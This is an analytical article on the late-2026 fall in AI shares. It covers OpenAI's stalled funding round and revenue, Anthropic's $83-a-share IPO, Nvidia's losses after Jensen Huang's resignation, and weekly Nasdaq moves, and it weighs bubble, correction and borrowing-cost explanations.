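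Investors in March paid about 36 times OpenAI's annualized revenue, based on its $852 billion valuation and the $2 billion a month in revenue it reported then. The autumn shares were about 30% cheaper by that measure because revenue had grown faster than the price. Investors still turned them down, which suggests that they trusted the growth less than in March or had better investments available.

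OpenAI was not clearly more expensive than Anthropic relative to revenue. The $1.5 trillion valuation that some investors expected for Anthropic in early November was 23 times its annualized July revenue of $65 billion, or 15 times the $100 billion it expected to reach by the end of the year. OpenAI's multiple, on the same accounting method, was 18, which is between the two. But revenue is worth less to shareholders when a company loses more than a dollar to earn each dollar of it, and OpenAI's third-quarter loss was about twice its second-quarter revenue. Some investors told the Financial Times that the two companies should be valued differently.

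The forecast of $35 billion in revenue for 2026 is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's growth. Its revenue was about $6 billion in the first quarter, if $2 billion a month was typical, and $6.7 billion in the second. Its annualized revenue was about $30 billion in July and $50 billion in September, so it probably took in around $10 billion in the third quarter. To meet the forecast, OpenAI would need only about $12 billion in the fourth quarter, or $4 billion a month, which is no more than it was already taking in during September.

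So either OpenAI will beat its forecast comfortably, or it expected growth to stop after an unusually good month. The first is more likely, since companies often give investors a forecast they are sure to meet. But an investor who had just seen two figures for September might not have assumed the more favorable explanation.

The forecast for 2027 is much more ambitious. If annualized revenue was still $50 billion in December 2026, it would have to grow by about 11% a month throughout 2027 for the year's revenue to reach $105 billion. It grew by about 20% a month in the third quarter, so OpenAI could reach that total even if growth slowed considerably. At a constant 5% a month, revenue for the year would be about $70 billion.

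### When OpenAI moved the market

On 8 October, news about OpenAI lowered share prices. The Financial Times published the $50 billion figure that day, and the Nasdaq fell 1.25%, its worst day since mid-August. CoreWeave lost 8%, Oracle 5.5% and Nvidia 2.9%. Investors treat the annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic as the clearest signal of demand for AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*, so they sold shares in the companies that supply the computing.

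The index had opened lower before the story came out, so OpenAI caused only part of that day's loss. The day's full loss was about 340 points, less than a sixth of what the Nasdaq lost between its record and the end of October, and the index regained nearly half of those points the next day. Doubts about OpenAI were therefore only a small cause of the sell-off.

The episode makes it harder to separate the two explanations. Doubts about demand for AI could have lowered share prices and put off OpenAI's investors at the same time, without either effect causing the other. Investors who cut their commitments "as AI shares fell" might then have done so for the same reason others were selling Nvidia.

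### Whether other private valuations fell

Anthropic is the best comparison because its sales were growing faster and its operating losses were smaller. Its expected valuation also fell, from about $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion by early November, Ehsan reports. That 25% drop was more than twice OpenAI's cut in percentage terms, which suggests that OpenAI's problems were not entirely its own.

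Something must therefore have affected both companies, and the fall in AI shares is the obvious candidate. The comparison isn't exact, because the $2 trillion was a hoped-for price that nobody had paid. Opinions about Anthropic's value also varied enormously. In early October the research firm New Constructs put it at about $150 billion and called the planned listing the most ridiculous of the year, according to 鲍. Investors had scaled back their hopes for both companies but still valued them more highly than in the spring. The $1.5 trillion was 55% above Anthropic's May valuation, and OpenAI's autumn price was about 47% above its March price.

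Employees and early investors also sell existing shares in private companies, and the prices of those shares can change between funding rounds. Nasdaq Private Market, a marketplace for such shares, publishes an estimated price for OpenAI. Polymarket users were betting on whether that price would imply a valuation of $1.25 trillion by the end of December. The bet was still open on 21 October, so existing shares had probably not reached that level while OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion. If so, buyers could get existing shares for less than new ones, though existing shares often sell at a discount because they carry fewer rights.

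Companies that own large stakes in OpenAI will be slower to show any change in their results. Microsoft's stake added $207 million to its net income in the quarter that ended on 30 September, after reducing it by $3.1 billion a year earlier. The quarter ended six days before the Nasdaq's record high, so the figure can't reflect the decline.

SoftBank has more at stake. It valued its investment in OpenAI at $79.6 billion on 31 March, and OpenAI accounted for nearly all of its Vision Fund arm's $46 billion investment gain over the previous year, according to Quartz (2026). If SoftBank based that valuation on the March round's price, the same shares would be worth about $117 billion with OpenAI valued at $1.25 trillion, and $131 billion at $1.4 trillion. The lower valuation would reduce SoftBank's paper gain by about $14 billion, but it would still report a large profit on the shares.

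SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* says that the company revalues its OpenAI shares every quarter and reports the change as a profit or loss. The first valuation after the October decline is due on 31 December. A valuation of $1.25 trillion would mostly repeat the round's price, but a lower one would mean that one of OpenAI's largest shareholders no longer accepted that price.

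## Whether the fall continued after October

The Nasdaq fell much further in November. On 20 November it closed at 22,617.73, 18.1% below its record, which wiped out its gain for the year. By 4 December it had recovered a little under a third of the loss and closed at 24,186, 12.4% below the record and 4.9% lower than at the end of October.

### What each view led investors to expect

None of the three explanations for October's decline included a November forecast precise enough to check, so their predictions have to be inferred from their arguments.

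If a bubble was deflating, shares would keep falling, though with sharp rallies along the way. Good results from chipmakers would not help for long, because investors would doubt that the orders could last. They would also be wary of buying new AI shares.

If the October decline was a correction in a healthy boom, good profits would bring buyers back and the index would start rising towards its record. This view included no date for the recovery, and Yardeni had warned that shares could fall further, so one bad month would not disprove it.

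If expensive credit was the cause, AI shares would fall as another rate rise became more likely and recover when yields eased. Shares of companies that relied on loans, such as CoreWeave, would move the most.

### From 6 November to 4 December

| Friday | Nasdaq | Change in the week | Below the record | S&P 500, change in the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October | 25,437 | −2.0% | 7.8% | −0.6% |
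| 6 November | 24,579 | −3.4% | 10.9% | −2.7% |
| 13 November | 25,136 | +2.3% | 8.9% | +2.5% |
| 20 November | 22,618 | −10.0% | 18.1% | −8.6% |
| 27 November | 24,130 | +6.7% | 12.6% | +5.6% |
| 4 December | 24,186 | +0.2% | 12.4% | 0.0% |

The Nasdaq Composite was in a correction by 5 November, when it closed 11.9% below its record. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Adds 264 Points as Tech Stocks Rebound* attributed that day's selling to fear that newly elected Democrats would obstruct data centers. The index rose out of the correction the following week and then fell back into it, which is probably why some reports date the correction to the week of 16 November.

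Reporters gave few reasons for the gain in the week to 13 November. Shares in Broadcom and AMD jumped midweek while their rival Nvidia was in trouble, and on Friday more than 60% of the companies in the S&P 500 rose. Inflation news was mixed. Wholesale prices rose a little less in October than economists had forecast, but they were 6.5% higher than a year earlier, the fastest yearly increase since November 2022.

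The next week, which ended on 20 November, was the worst of the decline. The Dow, which had risen slightly in October while investors sold AI shares, lost 8.0%, nearly as much as the Nasdaq. The Daily News' *Nasdaq composite goes negative for the year* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 had its worst week since April 2025 and entered a correction of its own. A few companies with little connection to AI, such as the cereal maker General Mills, still rose on the Friday. In 财联社's *美股收盘* (2026), carried by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Massimo Santicchia of the investment firm Procyon said that high prices were not the only cause and that the selling was spreading. The VIX closed at 35.89, up from 19.41 on 30 October.

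Shares then had their best week in more than a year, according to KSL's *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (2026). Jamie Cox of Harris Financial Group told Reuters that the market was "so oversold that a bounce was inevitable". Andrew Slimmon of Morgan Stanley thought that short-term traders had sold so many technology shares that they might have to buy some back. Both men pointed to how much traders had already sold, and neither offered a new reason to think that AI would be profitable.

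### Jensen Huang's resignation and Nvidia's results

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, and Colette Kress, the finance chief, took over temporarily. Nvidia lost just under $600 billion of market value that week. That was enough to lower the Nasdaq by about 1.2%, but the index still rose over the week.

Nvidia reported after the close on 17 November that its revenue had doubled in a year, but its shares fell on each of the next three days, including a 14% drop on 20 November. By then they had fallen for seven weeks in a row, their longest losing run since 2008, and had lost 46% of their value, or about $2.6 trillion.

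The bubble view would predict this, because investors ignored excellent sales and worried about the future. But Huang's departure could have hurt the shares in a healthy boom too. Cullen Rogers of Wedbush Fund Advisers said that whether the company could manage without its founder was "a Nvidia question, not an AI question", according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops Friday on Nvidia Fallout But Ends the Week Up*. Rogers manages the AI fund named after Dan Ives, so he has a reason to want investors to treat Nvidia's problems as separate from AI's.

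Nvidia's market value fell from $4.94 trillion on 30 October to a little over $3 trillion on 20 November. The Nasdaq, worth about $50 trillion, fell 11.1% between those dates. Nvidia's loss of about $1.9 trillion accounted for roughly 3.8 percentage points of that fall, or about a third. Without Nvidia, the index would still have dropped by about 8%.

The scandal may also have caused some of that 8%. José Torres, an economist at Interactive Brokers, said that evidence of Nvidia's chips reaching the wrong buyers in China had made investors fear stricter rules for the whole chip industry. He attributed AMD's 8.8% fall on 13 November to this fear.

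Huang returned to the job in the week ending 27 November, and members of Congress questioned him about security the following week. On 4 December Nvidia's shares fell another 7.8% after a report that the company had delayed filing its quarterly accounts with the regulator.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's IPO gave a leading AI developer its first public share price. The company published its listing documents on 26 October, in the last losing week of that month, and about two weeks later offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Bloomberg reported that investors had asked for roughly six times as many shares as were on sale, though they often ask for more than they want when they expect to get only part of an order.

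Anthropic set its final IPO price at $83 a share on 18 November, above the target range (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range*). This valued the company at about $1.5 trillion "fully diluted", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). This figure includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive later. The price was low only compared with the $2 trillion valuation that some investors had hoped for in early autumn.

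The table applies the same number of shares to the other prices.

| | Share price | Approximate valuation |
|---|---|---|
| First range | $70–78 | $1.27–1.41 trillion |
| Final offer price, 18 November | $83 | $1.5 trillion |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $2.0 trillion |
| Close, 19 November | $97 | $1.75 trillion |
| Close, 20 November | $89 | $1.6 trillion |

The amount raised is less certain. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gives $81.3 billion, a record, while Blakeley wrote that Anthropic raised $100 billion. At $83 each, the original 825 million shares would have brought in $68.5 billion, so Anthropic must have sold more shares than it first planned. Banks that run an IPO can often sell up to 15% more shares if demand is strong. Selling the full 15% would raise the total from $81.3 billion to about $93 billion, which might explain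 part of the gap. If the lower figure is right, Anthropic raised four times what OpenAI was seeking and sold about 5% of the company.

Anthropic's shares opened 34% above the offer price (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*) but closed the first day only 17% above it, so anyone who bought at the opening price had lost 13% by the evening. The shares fell 8.5% the next day and briefly dropped below $83 the week after. Employees had added to the supply, because they were allowed to sell 10% of their shares on the first day (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). The investment bank Needham was much more optimistic and set a target of $150 a share, which implies a valuation of about $2.7 trillion.

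Reporters treated Anthropic's offer price as a success for the optimists. Katz (2026) ran under the headline *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears*, and the Altoona Mirror's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026) saw a sign of "broad investor enthusiasm for AI stocks". The demand supports the correction view, but the enthusiasm did not spread to other AI shares. The Nasdaq fell 5.3% the day after Anthropic's debut.

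People who saw a bubble could cite the same trading as evidence. Some buyers paid $111.50 for shares that other investors had received for $83 a few hours earlier, which is hard to explain unless they hoped to resell them for even more. But banks usually price new shares a little low to be sure of selling them, so a 17% rise on the first day is not strange in itself.

In one of the worst weeks of the year, investors found at least $81.3 billion for the IPO of a company they trusted, while OpenAI was still short of $20 billion. That demand is better explained by investors becoming choosier than by money running out. The IPO also did not drain the market directly, since $81.3 billion is less than 0.2% of the value of the Nasdaq's shares.

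### OpenAI's stalled revenue

The Nasdaq closed at about 24,770 on 3 December, in its third good week out of four. It lost 586 points the next day, after The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November. That figure was roughly unchanged since September and nearly 20% below the company's target, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026).

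The stall fits OpenAI's forecast of $35 billion in revenue for 2026, which had looked too low after September's growth. At an annualized rate of $50 billion, fourth-quarter revenue would be $12.5 billion, close to the amount needed that quarter to meet the forecast.

Luke Lango called the report "arguably the worst news we've seen since the sell-off started", according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as OpenAI Sinks Tech Stocks*. Because Anthropic's revenue was growing well, he still thought customers were probably moving to other developers rather than giving up on AI. Anthropic's shares rose 4.1% that day, which suggests many investors agreed with him about OpenAI.

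Investors were less confident about the suppliers. CoreWeave fell 12.2% and Oracle, which has a $300 billion data center contract with OpenAI, fell 9.5%. Both would suffer if OpenAI lost customers to a rival. But AMD and Broadcom also fell by about 8% each, and a shift in demand from OpenAI to Anthropic should matter less to companies that can sell chips to either. Investors in those two were worried about total demand, stricter export rules, or both.

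### How the expectations compare with what happened

The bubble view came closest to predicting share prices. The Nasdaq kept falling, Nvidia's shares fell despite good results, and the rally at the end of November recovered only part of the loss. Against this view, Anthropic sold its shares above the planned range, and no hyperscaler is known to have cut its spending plans during these weeks.

The view that the fall was a correction did worse, since an investor who bought at the end of October expecting a recovery was losing money on 4 December. The index then needed to rise 14% to regain its record. trend.at's *US-Börsen mit deutlichen Abschlägen am Freitag* (2026) quotes a trader who thought the latest rebound looked increasingly tactical and saw too little conviction for a lasting turn. Still, the Nasdaq was up about 4% for the year, and investors continued to reward the AI developer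 with the best growth.

The borrowing-cost explanation fits the Nasdaq's direction over the whole period but not its weekly moves. Traders put the chance of a December rate rise at 71% on 30 October, 77% on 6 November and 90% on 13 November, and by 27 November they were almost certain of one. The Nasdaq rose in the week to 13 November and had its largest weekly gain when traders were most certain of a rate rise, although the explanation implies that shares should have fallen throughout. It fits the worst day, 20 November, better, because Anna Paulson, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, said that day that she was open to raising rates at several meetings in a row.

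The Nasdaq fell more than the change in government yields would suggest. The ten-year Treasury yield rose from 4.93% on 30 October to 5.01% on the afternoon of 4 December. If investors require a 9% return, an increase of that size lowers the present value of a profit due in ten years by about 0.7%, while the Nasdaq fell 4.9%. Newsday's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reported that yields eased on 4 December after a weak jobs report. AI shares fell hard that afternoon, even though more stocks in the S&P 500 were rising than falling. Wider credit spreads could still have hurt the companies that borrow most.

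### How little five weeks can prove

How far the Nasdaq fell after October depends heavily on the end date. From 30 October to 13 November it lost 1.2%, so an investor could have thought the decline was nearly over. The loss since 30 October had grown to 11.1% by 20 November, then narrowed to 4.9% by 4 December.

Chance alone could easily produce a fall of that last size. Suppose the Nasdaq's yearly returns have a standard deviation of 25%, meaning that they usually land within 25 percentage points of their average. Over five weeks the standard deviation is:

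25% × √(5 ÷ 52) = 7.8%

Five weeks of prices should change a careful investor's opinion only modestly. If the index has no tendency to rise or fall, it will lose 4.9% or more in about 26% of all five-week periods. If a deflating bubble produces such a loss half the time, an investor who thought the bubble and correction views equally likely on 30 October should then put the chance of a bubble at 0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.26), or about 66%. If it does so only 40% of the time, the chance is 61%.

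Past corrections give only a rough idea of how likely a further fall was. Christopher Larkin, who runs trading at the broker E*Trade, pointed out on 20 November that only five of the 15 corrections since 1983 had become bear markets, which are falls of at least 20%. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 15% and 58%.

The Nasdaq-100 had entered a bear market that same day, and the Composite was 2.4% short of one. The Nasdaq had also been through a bear market in 1998, well before the dot-com bubble ended, so a bear market in the Composite would not have settled the argument about a bubble.
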